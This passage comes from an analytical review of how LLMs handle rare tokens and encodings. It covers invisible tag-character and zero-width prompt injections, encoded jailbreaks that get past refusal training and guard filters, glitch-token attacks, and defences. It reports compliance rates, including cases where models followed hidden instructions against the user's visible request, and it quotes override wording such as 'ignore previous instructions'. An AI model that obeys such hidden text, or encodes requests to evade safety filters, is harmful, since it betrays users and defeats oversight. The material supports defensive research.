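The middle column also needs careful reading. Aiersilan and colleagues conclude that the tag characters don't survive Llama 3's tokenizer. But that tokenizer works on bytes and can represent any character, so either another part of the service removed them or the model received them and didn't act on them. For Qwen2.5 72B, they conclude that the model was either unable or not inclined to follow the instruction. Another possibility is that it received the characters but failed to decode them.

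In additional tests with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of the instruction, and the researchers infer that OpenAI removes tag characters from ChatGPT's input. Google, by contrast, has said it doesn't regard tag characters as a security issue in Gemini. Claude Opus 5 decoded the instruction without being asked but did not obey it. It told the user that the message contained hidden characters, summarized the instruction and said it had not acted on it.

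Users can produce the same outcome with a sentence of their own. In August 2026 the researchers added various visible requests to the pasted assignment and counted how often the code phrase still appeared:

| Visible request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Ignore any injected instructions | 1 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Treat the pasted text as data | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
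| Add no reminder, closing line or signature | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Surprisingly, the two larger models nearly always followed the invisible text in the last row, even though a visible request directly ruled out the response that text specified. The reasoning displayed in Grok's web interface described the conflict and a decision to follow the hidden instruction. A statement about which text had authority worked much better than a rule about the form of the answer. The models could presumably decode the invisible text equally well in every row, so the difference most likely lies in whether they treated it as an instruction.

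### With and without hints and tools

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, ran the most controlled test and found far less obedience. He hid an instruction between the first and second words of each of 30 trivia questions, telling the model to reply with a wrong word. One version wrote the instruction in tag characters. The other wrote each character as eight binary digits, using two zero-width characters for 0 and 1, so a 12-character instruction became 96 invisible characters.

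The system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message, gave one of three levels of help: no mention of hidden text, the names of the characters and the fact that they encoded an instruction, or the full decoding rule. A fourth condition combined the full rule with a hidden instruction to ignore all previous instructions. Graves ran every test with and without a tool for running Python, and graded 8,308 responses. He counted a response as compliant only if it contained the hidden word and not the correct answer.

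| Model | Without tools | With tools | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The first two columns average over both encodings and all levels of help, and the last two also average over runs with and without tools. The most important result appears only when these conditions are separated. With neither a hint nor tools, no model complied more than 1.1 percent of the time. With tools but no hint, compliance ranged from 0 to 11 percent. With both a hint and tools, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters, even when the hint only named the characters without giving the rule.

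Tools mainly raise $d$, because a few lines of Python decode either format reliably. The hint's effect is harder to interpret, because it may have raised both $u$ and $a$. It reveals that there is something to decode, but it also comes from the system prompt, which normally has more authority than the user. A developer who announces there that the text contains a hidden instruction comes close to endorsing it. Graves treats the hinted results as a measure of capability.

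GPT-5.2 always scored near zero with tag characters, even when it was given the rule and a tool. Graves suggests that OpenAI's tokenizers merge these characters. That seems unlikely to be the whole reason, since a byte-level tokenizer keeps the information however it groups the bytes. A filter in front of the model would be a simpler explanation, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether there is one.

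The wording of the hidden message also affected compliance. Graves reports that an aggressive wording, which told the model to ignore previous instructions, lowered compliance from 32.0 to 23.9 percent in Opus 4 and from 11.8 to 6.1 percent in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7 to 59.6 percent in Sonnet 4. These averages aren't directly comparable, because he used the aggressive wording only with the full decoding rule, while the neutral averages include runs without any hint, in which models rarely complied. Without those runs, and assuming groups of equal size, the neutral rate is roughly 63 to 66 percent for Sonnet and 45 to 48 percent for Opus. By that comparison, the aggressive wording didn't make Sonnet more compliant and cut Opus's compliance by about half. Opus apparently decoded many of these messages and then declined to follow them.

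### Why the two tests disagree

Claude 4 models complied in every homework trial and almost never in Graves's trials without hints, but the two tests differed in several ways. Graves's hidden instruction was very short and sat inside a sentence, while the homework instruction was longer and followed the visible text. Graves also gave no credit for answers that contained both words, and the homework ratings are based partly on other people's reports.

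The hidden instructions differ in how they relate to the visible task. A code phrase at the end of an essay leaves the essay intact, whereas a wrong answer to a trivia question replaces what the user wanted. Chang and colleagues found something similar with plain text, using 40 standard injection tests in which GPT-5.6 Luna never carried out the attacker's instruction. They rewrote the tests so that the instruction stayed on the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition and changed only the content of an action or answer. The model then complied in 17.5 percent of cases. Because they changed all three properties together, the test doesn't show which one mattered.

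Conflict with the user's wishes can't explain everything, because Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden homework instruction against an explicit request. An easy way to find out what else matters would be to run Graves's models on the homework instruction and the models from the homework test on Graves's questions.

### Encoded text in documents and web pages

In both tests, the hidden text was in the user's own message, but prompt injection usually arrives in a web page or file that the model reads for the user. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models in this setting. A user asked for a summary of a blog post that contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up a company secret and send it to an outside server. The researchers used 89 phrasings of the attack, each in plain text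 and in 11 altered forms, and ran every combination once per model.

In this test, instructions worked best in plain text, with a success rate of slightly over 12 percent across all models. Light changes that left the words readable did about as well or somewhat worse, while unfamiliar encodings such as Base64, binary digits and emoji substitutions did much worse.

Rall and colleagues infer that even models with 8 billion parameters now reliably detect Base64. A simpler explanation is that many of the models couldn't decode it. The agent had no tool for running code, and in the earlier cipher tests Llama 3.1 8B failed to write even one common word in Base64. The researchers give the same explanation for the binary version, which they believe no model could decode. Six of the 28 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, had a success rate of 0.0 percent across all versions. Because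 these six didn't follow the plain instruction either, their results don't show whether encoding made a difference.

In some cases, models have acted on encoded text from a file or web page. Chang and colleagues describe one in which a user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF. Claude rejected a destructive command in plain text but ran an encoded version that came with a request to decode it. In another case, tag characters in an installed skill, a file of instructions that extends what an agent can do, led Claude to run a command. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that a security-testing agent found a Base64 string on a web page and decoded it unasked, taking it for evidence of a vulnerability. In each case, the user or the agent's role had given the model a reason to decode the text or trust its source, so these cases are poor evidence of how a model would treat a stray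 encoded string in a document that the user wants summarized.

Larger studies of prompt injection seldom isolate encoding. According to Chang and colleagues, most attacks in nine common benchmarks are in human-readable text, although encoding them would take little work. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, found obfuscation, which they define to include rewording and translation, in 5 percent of 4,663 attack templates from benchmarks but in 69 percent of 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Only about 2 percent of the competition's distinct submissions succeeded, so the 69 percent measures what attackers tried. Their text also had to get past detectors, so they had reason to disguise it even if that made the model less likely to obey.

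In another competition, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through emails, files and web pages. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these rates combine every kind of attack. In July 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and pointed to its system card, the report published with the model (quoted in Willison, 2026). His remark is also about prompt injection in general, and it includes no figure or mention of encoded instructions.

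### Size, reasoning and training

Larger models are better at decoding unfamiliar input, but they are not consistently more or less likely to obey it. In the web-page test, over all versions of the attack, Qwen3 obeyed 28.3 percent of the time at 235 billion parameters and 8.2 percent at 32 billion, while Hermes 4 obeyed 0.1 percent of the time at 405 billion and 6.0 percent at 70 billion. If models simply ignored rare input, size should make them no more likely to act on it, and if they obeyed whatever they could decode, larger models should act on it more often, so the results fit neither explanation.

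The effect of reasoning has not been properly measured, because none of these studies tests one model on the same encoded instruction with reasoning on and off. Written reasoning might make decoding easier, as Python did in Graves's test. It also gives the model an opportunity to recognize that the decoded text has no authority, though Grok identified a conflict and still followed the hidden text.

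Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, so that a web page can't overrule the user. Rall and colleagues credit this training for the resistance of OpenAI's models, which complied at most 1.2 percent of the time. But Google's and Amazon's models did about as well, and the companies' models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of this training. A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained to rank instructions and one not.

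Research on models' internal workings suggests how a model can decode a command without obeying it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave small open models a command such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", either as a request to execute or as a note to summarize. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors could distinguish the two uses, even when quotation marks suggested the wrong answer. It scored 0.924 for Qwen2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

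Yu and colleagues then took pairs of requests that called for different tools and swapped the part of the model's internal vector along the direction separating instructions from data. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool. At layers 18 to 22, it changed 82 to 98 percent of choices. A model can thus represent a text's role at layers well before those where that representation has much influence on its actions. The experiments used only plain English, and the swapped requests differed in more than their role. Still, the same classifier could be applied to encoded commands to see whether a model that decodes one represents it as an instruction or as data.

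### The missing experiment

Sorted by kind of input, the evidence has large gaps where the text is not part of the user's message:

| Input | In the user's message | In a document or web page |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained token | Often misread; no instruction to recover | No instruction to recover |
| Familiar tokens, unusual split | Followed, with some loss of accuracy | No measurement |
| Letters shifted to other scripts | Sometimes followed when nothing else is there | No measurement |
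| Tag characters | Nearly never to always, depending on model, wording and hints | Single cases |
| Base64 | Decoded well on request by large models | Followed less often than plain text |

An experiment could use a harmless instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish", and ask for a summary of an English document. The model would receive four versions of the document: unchanged, with the encoded instruction, with random characters of equal length, and with the instruction in plain words. For tag characters, the random version should use random letters converted to tag characters, so that its bytes resemble those of the encoded instruction. If both the encoded and random versions make the summary worse, the characters disrupt the model regardless of what they spell.

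A separate conversation that asks the model to decode the string would measure $d$, and the plain version gives an estimate of $a$. The remaining factor follows from

$$u \approx \frac{P(\text{obeyed})}{d \cdot a}.$$

Suppose a model decodes 90 percent of the strings on request, follows the plain instruction in 40 percent of documents and the encoded one in 9 percent. Then $u$ is about $0.09/(0.9 \cdot 0.4) = 0.25$. This assumes that the model is as likely to follow an instruction it had to decode as one in plain words. Claude Opus 5's warning suggests that some models treat hidden text as suspicious, which would make the estimate too low. Counting replies that mention the hidden text would help correct it.

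Tests should also put the same strings in the user's message and in a tool's output, with reasoning on and off, and with one instruction that fits the task and another that replaces it. Measuring low rates takes many trials. A model that never obeys in 90 runs could still have a true rate slightly over 3 percent, and it takes about 300 runs without a single case to put the rate below 1 percent.

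## What rare input means for security

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests using examples written mostly in ordinary text. When a user writes such a request in an unusual form, the model may interpret it correctly without recognizing it as one it should refuse. This differs from prompt injection because the request comes from someone entitled to give instructions.

There are two expectations about whether models will refuse harmful requests written in unusual text. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in 2023 that safety training generalizes less far than a model's abilities do, which they called mismatched generalization (recounted in Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, 2026). If they are right, refusals should become rarer as the text becomes stranger, until the model can no longer read it. The other expectation is that refusal, like everything else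 the model does, depends on working out what the text means. A model that understood a harmful request would then also recognize the harm, and a model that couldn't read the request would be unable to carry it out.

*aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of models including the GPT and Grok families, supports the first expectation in general terms. It concludes that safety behaviour is fragmented and fails to generalize beyond familiar risks. But results varied less within its tests on input unlike the training data (13.6 points) than within its jailbreak tests (47 points).

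### Refusals in two unusual alphabets

Zhang and colleagues gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They wrote each request in plain text, in look-alike letters from other scripts (homoglyphs), and in Unicode's bold mathematical letters. In the encoded messages, they also announced the encoding and asked the model to work with it. The table shows the percentage of harmful and harmless requests that each model refused.

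| Model | Plain text: harmful, harmless | Look-alike letters: harmful, harmless | Mathematical bold: harmful, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92, 10 | 99, 99 | 59, 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92, 11 | 92, 33 | 86, 9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95, 16 | 93, 51 | 44, 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 38, 1 | 91, 66 | 100, 100 |

Each expectation holds for some of these models. Tülu 3 could read the bold letters perfectly but refused fewer than half of the harmful requests written in them, as mismatched generalization predicts. Qwen2.5 could also read them, and it refused almost the same requests as in plain text. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters at all and refused everything.

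The results for look-alike letters show why tests need harmless requests as well as harmful ones. All four models refused at least 91 percent of the harmful requests, but Llama refused the harmless ones just as often, so its refusals didn't show that it could tell the two apart. Much of this was a reaction to being told that the text was encoded. When harmless requests were introduced as encoded but written in plain text, Llama still refused 83 percent of them, while Qwen2.5 refused 12 percent.

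In early 2025, Erziev found models more resistant to encoded harmful requests than he had expected. Some of that resistance may have been a reaction to the encoding itself rather than to the harmful content. His only harmless test message was a two-word phrase, which is not enough to rule this out.

Training can improve a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when they are encoded. Tülu 3's developers released the model at three stages of its training, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much more often each stage refused harmful requests than harmless ones. From the first stage to the last, this difference grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 in look-alike letters. The gains were similar, but the difference for encoded requests was still 34 points smaller at the last stage. A test with only harmful requests would not have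 shown the improvement, because refusals of those fell from 99 to 94 percent. All four models are small, so the results may not hold for the largest current ones.

### Understanding without caution

Wolf and colleagues tested the two expectations more directly by changing how the text was split into tokens but not the text itself. For 200 harmful requests, they used an automatic search to find splits that OLMo-2-7B was likely to answer. The model gave unsafe answers to 40 percent of the requests.

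A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors recognized all the harmful requests when they were split into tokens normally, 60 percent when they were split randomly, and 32 percent when they were split in the ways found by the search. A second classifier, which identified the topic of a request, lost no more accuracy from the searched splits than from random splits that added as many tokens. Adding the direction associated with refusal back into the model's vectors made the model refuse again. So a model's vectors can still represent the topic of a request after losing the signal that makes the model refuse.

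The researchers then trained the model to treat re-split prompts like normal ones. When the training used only harmless prompts, the model's internal vectors for re-split harmful requests moved about three quarters of the way towards those for the normal versions, but it still gave unsafe answers to 31.5 percent of the requests. When the training also included harmful requests, the rate fell to between 2 and 4 percent. Better understanding alone made the model little more cautious, which is strong evidence that the two don't always occur together.

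Safety training on one kind of unusual input can carry over to another. Random spelling errors raised the original model's rate of unsafe responses from 0 to 19.5 percent. Two of the models trained with harmful re-split prompts stayed at or below 1 percent, although their training contained no spelling errors. The model trained only on harmless prompts reached 26.5 percent.

### How often glitch tokens lead to unsafe answers

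Glitch tokens may help a harmful request get past a model's caution. A badly trained token can't carry the request itself, but it may disrupt how the model judges the rest of the message. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues exploited glitch tokens and found an average unsafe rate of 96.36 percent. After they repaired the tokens' vectors with GlitchEdit, the rate fell to 2.87 percent. They disclosed the problem to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

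Tang and colleagues, largely the same team, found a much lower rate when they tested GlitchPatch. For each of three models, they wrote 1,000 harmful requests containing one glitch token each. On average, 23.4 percent of the answers were unsafe, ranging from 17.3 percent for Llama 3.1 70B to 30.9 percent for Mistral-7B. GlitchPatch reduced the average to 6.1 percent. It changes only the tokens, not the text, so the 17.3-point drop must come from how the tokenizer encoded the string. The researchers didn't run the same requests without the glitch strings, so the models might have given some of the remaining unsafe answers anyway.

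Several differences could explain the gap between 96.36 and 23.4 percent:

- **Tokens.** The GlitchPatch test drew tokens at random from all those that failed repetition, spelling or counting, and many of them are probably harmless. But even if every unsafe answer came from a token that fails repetition, the average rate for such tokens would be only about 43 percent. If the earlier study selected tokens for their effect, its rate would be higher for that reason.
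- **Requests and models.** Someone who deliberately exploits a token will do better than someone who places a random one in a sentence, and models differ in how readily they refuse.
- **Judges.** In the GlitchPatch test, GPT-5.6-Terra judged answers of at most 64 tokens and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100. Other judges can be far less reliable. The one that Zhang and colleagues tried labeled 61 to 70 percent of answers to harmless plain-text requests as successful attacks.

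A more lenient judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both studies tested the GlitchEdit repair. In one, it reduced the share of unsafe answers from 23.4 percent to 8.8 percent, and in the other, from 96.36 percent to 2.87 percent. If the only difference were that one judge was more lenient, that judge's study should have had the lower rate both before and after the repair.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also reports that the effect transfers to other model families, other tokenizers, and commercial and moderation systems. A badly trained vector can't explain all of this, because a different tokenizer will often split the same string into several familiar tokens. Part of the effect may come from putting any strange string into a request. Testing ordinary nonsense strings alongside the glitch tokens would show how large that part is.

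### Filters that read less than the model

Many services check requests with a separate filter, often a smaller language model. If the main model can decode an encoding that the filter can't, a harmful request in that encoding gets past the filter to the main model.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in 19 encodings. In true ciphers, neither filter blocked more than 2 of the 100. This is unsurprising because the filters' underlying models could not decode most of the encodings. Letting such text through does no harm if nothing behind the filter can read it, but GPT-4 could already decode a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3 in 2023, and larger models now read base64 well.

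Filters also differ from one another. On text in full-width letters, the wide Latin letters found in Chinese and Japanese text, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none. Filters can also fail for reasons other than misreading the text. When invisible characters were inserted, both filters blocked most of the requests, but they judged 7 or 8 in 100 safe even though their internal vectors contained the harmful content. A classifier can find information in these vectors that the filter doesn't use, so this doesn't prove that the filter understood those requests.

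Improving the filter has limits. *Unread or Unenforced?* cites a proof by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. Fairoze and colleagues also built prompts that got past four commercial systems and fourteen open filters. Xin and colleagues found that filtering both input and output caught nearly every attack they tried. The findings are compatible because the proof covers every possible prompt, while Xin and colleagues tested only known attacks. An output filter also provides a second chance to catch an encoded request if the model answers it in plain English.

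Blocking all unusual input would also block harmless users. Full-width letters are normal in East Asian text, and a harmless ROT13 message paused Sweigart's chat with Claude. Filters can be too strict even with ordinary text. WildGuard blocked 45 of 100 harmless plain-text requests whose topics resembled harmful ones.

### Errors that nobody intended

Glitch tokens also cause trouble for people who use them by accident. Tang and colleagues searched four standard benchmarks and found at least one glitch token in 1.9 percent of the questions, averaged over ten models. The figure was 0.6 percent for school mathematics and 7.6 percent for programming tasks. Programming tasks are more likely to contain them because many glitch tokens are names of variables and functions, or parts of those names.

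Most of these encounters do no damage, since few benchmark answers changed when the researchers repaired the tokens. The risk is greater when the exact name matters. Mistral-7B succeeded 36.7 percent of the time when asked to copy a sentence containing a glitch token exactly, and Llama 3.1 70B, which has ten times as many parameters, succeeded only 45.2 percent of the time. A miscopied variable name will often stop a program from running, which reveals the error. But a model that misreads a product name can fluently describe the wrong product, as with `fortawesome`, and an agent may copy the mistake into a database or pass it to another tool.

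### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to delete characters that readers can't see. OpenAI appears to do this with tag characters, although deleting them breaks a few flag emojis. Zero-width characters are harder to remove because Persian and several Indian scripts need some of them for correct spelling. Unassigned codes have no legitimate use yet, but the list of them changes with each new version of Unicode. Deleting all these characters still wouldn't stop text written in musical symbols or bold letters, which are valid characters, and Erziev argues that blocking most of Unicode is hardly a solution.

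A service can also decode text before filtering it. According to *Unread or Unenforced?*, a system called DecipherGuard (2025) does this and repairs much of the filters' weakness against encoded requests. Erziev objects that a filter can list well-known formats like base64 but not the huge number of encodings that models can read. His own main encodings are easier to handle than this suggests. Because they all add multiples of 256, one rule recovers the original code $c$ from the new code $c'$:

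$$c = c' \bmod 256.$$

The shifted "a" in Byzantine notation has the code 118,881, which leaves a remainder of 97, the code for "a", when divided by 256. The same rule decodes tag characters. A filter could check each message both as written and in this reduced form, though nobody appears to have tested this. It would double the amount of text to check, and ordinary Chinese text would turn into random characters that might cause false alarms. The rule also fails for other kinds of encoding, although models seem to read far fewer of those.

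Checking tokens instead of characters helps with both unusual splits and glitch tokens. A service that accepts only text already prevents attacks through unusual splits, because its own tokenizer chooses the tokens. A service that accepts token sequences can prevent them by converting the tokens to text and tokenizing it again. For glitch tokens, checking tokens is more precise than searching text, because a search for "rastructure" would also match every "Infrastructure". The lookup in GlitchPatch takes at most about a quarter of a millisecond. However, using the check to refuse every message with a glitch token would be a poor choice, because it would block about one programming task in 13.

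Cleaning the vocabulary removes rarely trained tokens before they can cause failures. Chizhov and colleagues built a tokenizer that prevented most failures to repeat tokens, but they did not measure unsafe answers. The method suits new models, since changing a finished model's vocabulary can impair its handling of ordinary words. It does not address encodings made of well-trained tokens.

Repairs for existing models are the only defence against glitch tokens with measured effects on safety. The table combines the GlitchPatch safety test on three models with the costs measured on ten:

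| Repair | Unsafe answers | Normal tokens broken, all ten models | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | – | – |
| GlitchProber | 21.2% | 382 | About 9.2% |
| GlitchCleaner | 15.6% | 713 | About 1% |
| GlitchEdit | 8.8% | 182 | None |
| GlitchPatch | 6.1% | 0 | Under 0.1% |

GlitchEdit fixes fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but prevents far more unsafe answers, so a token's results on repetition, spelling and counting tasks are an imperfect guide to its safety. GlitchPatch adds little to response time when one request in ten contains a repaired token. Its table of replacements must be rebuilt whenever the model changes, which takes between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors.

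The training that Wolf and colleagues tested protects against unusual splits without needing a list of them. In one version, the original model reads the prompt in its canonical tokens $t_c$ and writes an answer $y$. The new model reads the same prompt in other tokens $t$, and training reduces

$$\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid t_c, y_{<j}) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid t, y_{<j})\big),$$

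where KL measures how far the two models' predictions differ at each point in the answer. On OLMo-2-7B, this cut unsafe answers from 40 to 2 percent and barely changed refusals of safe prompts, from 6.5 to 6.8 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on re-split prompts was equally effective but raised those refusals to 23.5 percent.

During training, only the prompts should be split into tokens in unusual ways. If the answer could also appear in eight equally likely splits, the model would have to predict the split as well as the text, and its loss could not fall below $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ nats even if it predicted the text perfectly. One model trained on re-split answers produced non-canonical tokens 42 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent for models trained on re-split prompts alone.

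This protection somewhat lowered the models' accuracy on general benchmarks. In two of the three model families, the version described above also made the models more vulnerable to attacks that add a strange string to the request. Another version, which matches the models' internal vectors at the end of the prompt, made all three families less vulnerable to both kinds of attack, but it lowered the two smaller models' accuracy more than any other version did.

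Limiting an agent's permissions works even if the model decodes a hidden instruction and tries to obey it. The attack in Rall and colleagues' web-page test fails in any encoding if the agent can't look up company secrets or can't contact outside servers, and summarizing a blog post requires neither ability. These limits make the agent less convenient, because it has to ask for approval more often and can't simply carry out instructions in a document, even when the user wants it to. No one seems to have measured how well such limits work against encoded instructions, and they don't stop a model from giving a harmful answer to the user who asked for it.

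## What rare tokens mean for interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and internal vectors to find out how it produces its answers. Rare tokens can help because they keep traces of the training data and method that are hard to see in common tokens. Rare tokens can also distort results, since many tools compare vectors without accounting for how often each token appeared in training.

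### Short and long vectors in gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the training text was mostly English and focused on science, code and general knowledge. The model's tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. GPT-5 has largely the same vocabulary, so outsiders can use the public weights of gpt-oss to choose tokens for testing GPT-5, whose weights are closed.

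An analysis from September 2025 plotted the length of every row in gpt-oss's embedding matrix. About 936 rows, nearly all for reserved placeholders, formed a separate group with lengths around 2. The group also includes the bytes F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8, and a token with the bytes BE B3 E9 97 A8. This token is the UTF-8 encoding of 澳门, the Chinese name for Macau (E6 BE B3 E9 97 A8), without its first byte. It is probably a BPE leftover, like `entucky`. The analysis suggests that it mixes two Chinese encodings, but the UTF-8 explanation is simpler.

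The analysis attributes the short vectors to weight decay. In a Hacker News discussion of it, copied on frontpage, one reader objected that developers usually exempt embeddings from weight decay. Another suggested that the vectors had kept their starting values, which fits the lengths better. At the decay rate in the earlier example (0.9999 per step for 100,000 steps), a vector that ended at length 2 would have started at about 44,000. The longest English token's vector is about 247, so decay must have been much weaker, or absent.

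Either way, the tokens almost certainly never appeared as input during training. The dispute matters more for the analysis's proposal to estimate the number of training steps from how far these vectors had shrunk. If they never shrank, their lengths can't be used to make that estimate.

The longest vectors are harder to explain. Among English tokens, they belong to words such as `_accordingly`, `_code` and `The`, which are common or useful in reasoning. But the non-English tokens with the longest vectors, at around 195 to 214, include Abkhaz word fragments, Thai phrases about football, and many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. One possible cause is the Adam optimizer, which moves the vectors of rare tokens further than those of common ones for the same gradient. Nobody seems to have tested this on gpt-oss.

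### What GPT-5's answers reveal about its data

The analysis tested five OpenAI models on the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors. Each model had to translate every token and name its language, four times. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. Of the 49 tokens listed, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time.

A correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in training, though not of where it occurred, because a model can't read the characters inside a single token it has never seen. Phrases with more GitHub search results tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448), and some projects there contain lists of phrases to block. GPT-5 may therefore have learned the phrases from content filters rather than from the websites themselves. One reader in the Hacker News discussion warned that many of the translations in the analysis were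 badly wrong, which casts some doubt on the scoring.

Wrong answers are much weaker evidence. According to the analysis, the phrases the models didn't recognize were probably absent from training, but the vector lengths suggest otherwise. The larger gpt-oss model got 26 of the 49 tokens wrong every time, even though all of them have long vectors. If its input and output matrices are separate, and if training began from short random vectors, these vectors could have grown only when their tokens were in the input. The model probably saw the tokens but didn't learn to translate them.

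A model can learn a token's meaning without being able to write the token. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word for "people". This answer would fail a repetition test, although the model seems to have recovered the word's rough meaning.

### Tokenizers as evidence about training data

An outsider can learn something about the training data from the vocabulary alone. One of OpenAI's older tokenizers has a token for `davidjl`, part of the username of a frequent poster in a Reddit forum about counting. Few other texts would contain that name often enough to create a token, so the token suggests that the tokenizer's data included the forum.

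Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a general test of whether a tokenizer's training data included a particular dataset. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens make such a test possible. In their simplified model of BPE, a string $t$ enters the vocabulary $V$ if it occurs at least $\theta$ times in the corpus $C$:

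$$t \in V \iff \text{freq}_{C\setminus D}(t) + \mathbb{1}[D \subseteq C]\;\text{freq}_D(t) \;\ge\; \theta.$$

$D$ is the dataset in question, $C \setminus D$ is the rest of the corpus, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the corpus included $D$ and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the threshold is 100 and a username occurs 80 times in $D$ and 40 times elsewhere. The username becomes a token only if the corpus includes $D$. A word that occurs 5,000 times elsewhere becomes a token either way, so it provides no evidence about whether the corpus includes $D$.

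An investigator doesn't know the real counts but can estimate the chances by training other tokenizers on similar data, some with $D$ and some without. If a string becomes a token 60 percent of the time with $D$ and 5 percent without it, finding that token makes the odds that $D$ was included 12 times higher. If the tokens were independent of each other, the best test would add up the evidence from all of them:

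$$\Lambda(D) = \sum_i \log \frac{P(e_i \mid D \subseteq C)}{P(e_i \mid D \not\subseteq C)},$$

where $e_i$ records whether string $i$ is in the vocabulary. In practice, Jain and colleagues approximate this sum. They split the text of $D$ with the target tokenizer and measure how much of it falls on tokens that are rare in the comparison tokenizers. They then compare this share with what those tokenizers give when their data exclude $D$.

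They tested the method on pages from 4,133 websites, half of which they used to train the target tokenizer. The table compares the method with Tong and colleagues' best method, which counts shared distinctive tokens. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen website from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Vocabulary size | AUC: shared tokens | AUC: rare-token share | Websites detected at 1% false alarms: shared tokens, rare-token share |
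|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8%, 23.5% |
| 140,000 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7%, 27.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6%, 36.8% |

Larger vocabularies reveal more because they include rarer strings. The new method also needs only 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers, compared with 96 for the older one. But even its best result is weak evidence that a particular website was in a tokenizer's data when few of the candidates were. If the data included 100 of 10,000 candidate websites, the method would flag about 37 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so nearly three quarters of the flagged websites would not have been in the data.

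Deleting rare tokens from the vocabulary gives only partial protection. Text that used a deleted distinctive token splits into more pieces, which an investigator can also measure. Deleting all tokens with fewer than 256 occurrences lowered the AUC to about 0.59, but it removed roughly 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens. Milder filtering appeared to raise the AUC in smaller vocabularies, from 0.750 to 0.823 in one case, probably because the researchers tuned their method to the filtered tokenizers but used fixed settings for the unfiltered ones. The unfiltered results may therefore underestimate how much an investigator can learn from a vocabulary.

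All of this evidence is about the tokenizer's data. Tong and colleagues treat that data as representative of the model's training data, but under-trained tokens often arise because the two differ. The tokens most informative about the tokenizer's data may therefore be ones that the model hardly ever saw. GPT-3.5, for example, repeated `_davidjl` as "justice". A stronger case would use the vocabulary to show that the tokenizer's data included a string, and the model's answers to show that the model learned it too.

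### Glitch tokens as fingerprints

Glitch tokens also helped people work out which base model a product used. In February 2023, a user reported that OpenAI's base model code-davinci-002 often answered "distribute" or "disperse" when asked to repeat `_SolidGoldMagikarp`. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably wrote "distribute", while text-davinci-002 reliably wrote "disperse". Instruction-tuned models outside the GPT-3.5 family behaved quite differently.

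The fingerprint probably survived because fine-tuning data rarely contains such a token, so its vector stays close to its value in the base model. But the three tuned models didn't all give the same answer, so fine-tuning can still change the reply. The method also requires a token that both tokenizers contain.

### Frequency in the geometry of embeddings

Researchers often assume that tokens with similar vectors have similar meanings, but the vectors also reflect how often the tokens occurred. *GPT2 is unigram-ist*, a blog post from 2024, demonstrates this with GPT-2's unembedding matrix. Its author searched for a single vector $x$ that would make the model's output probabilities match the overall frequencies of the tokens:

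$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,x) \approx f,$$

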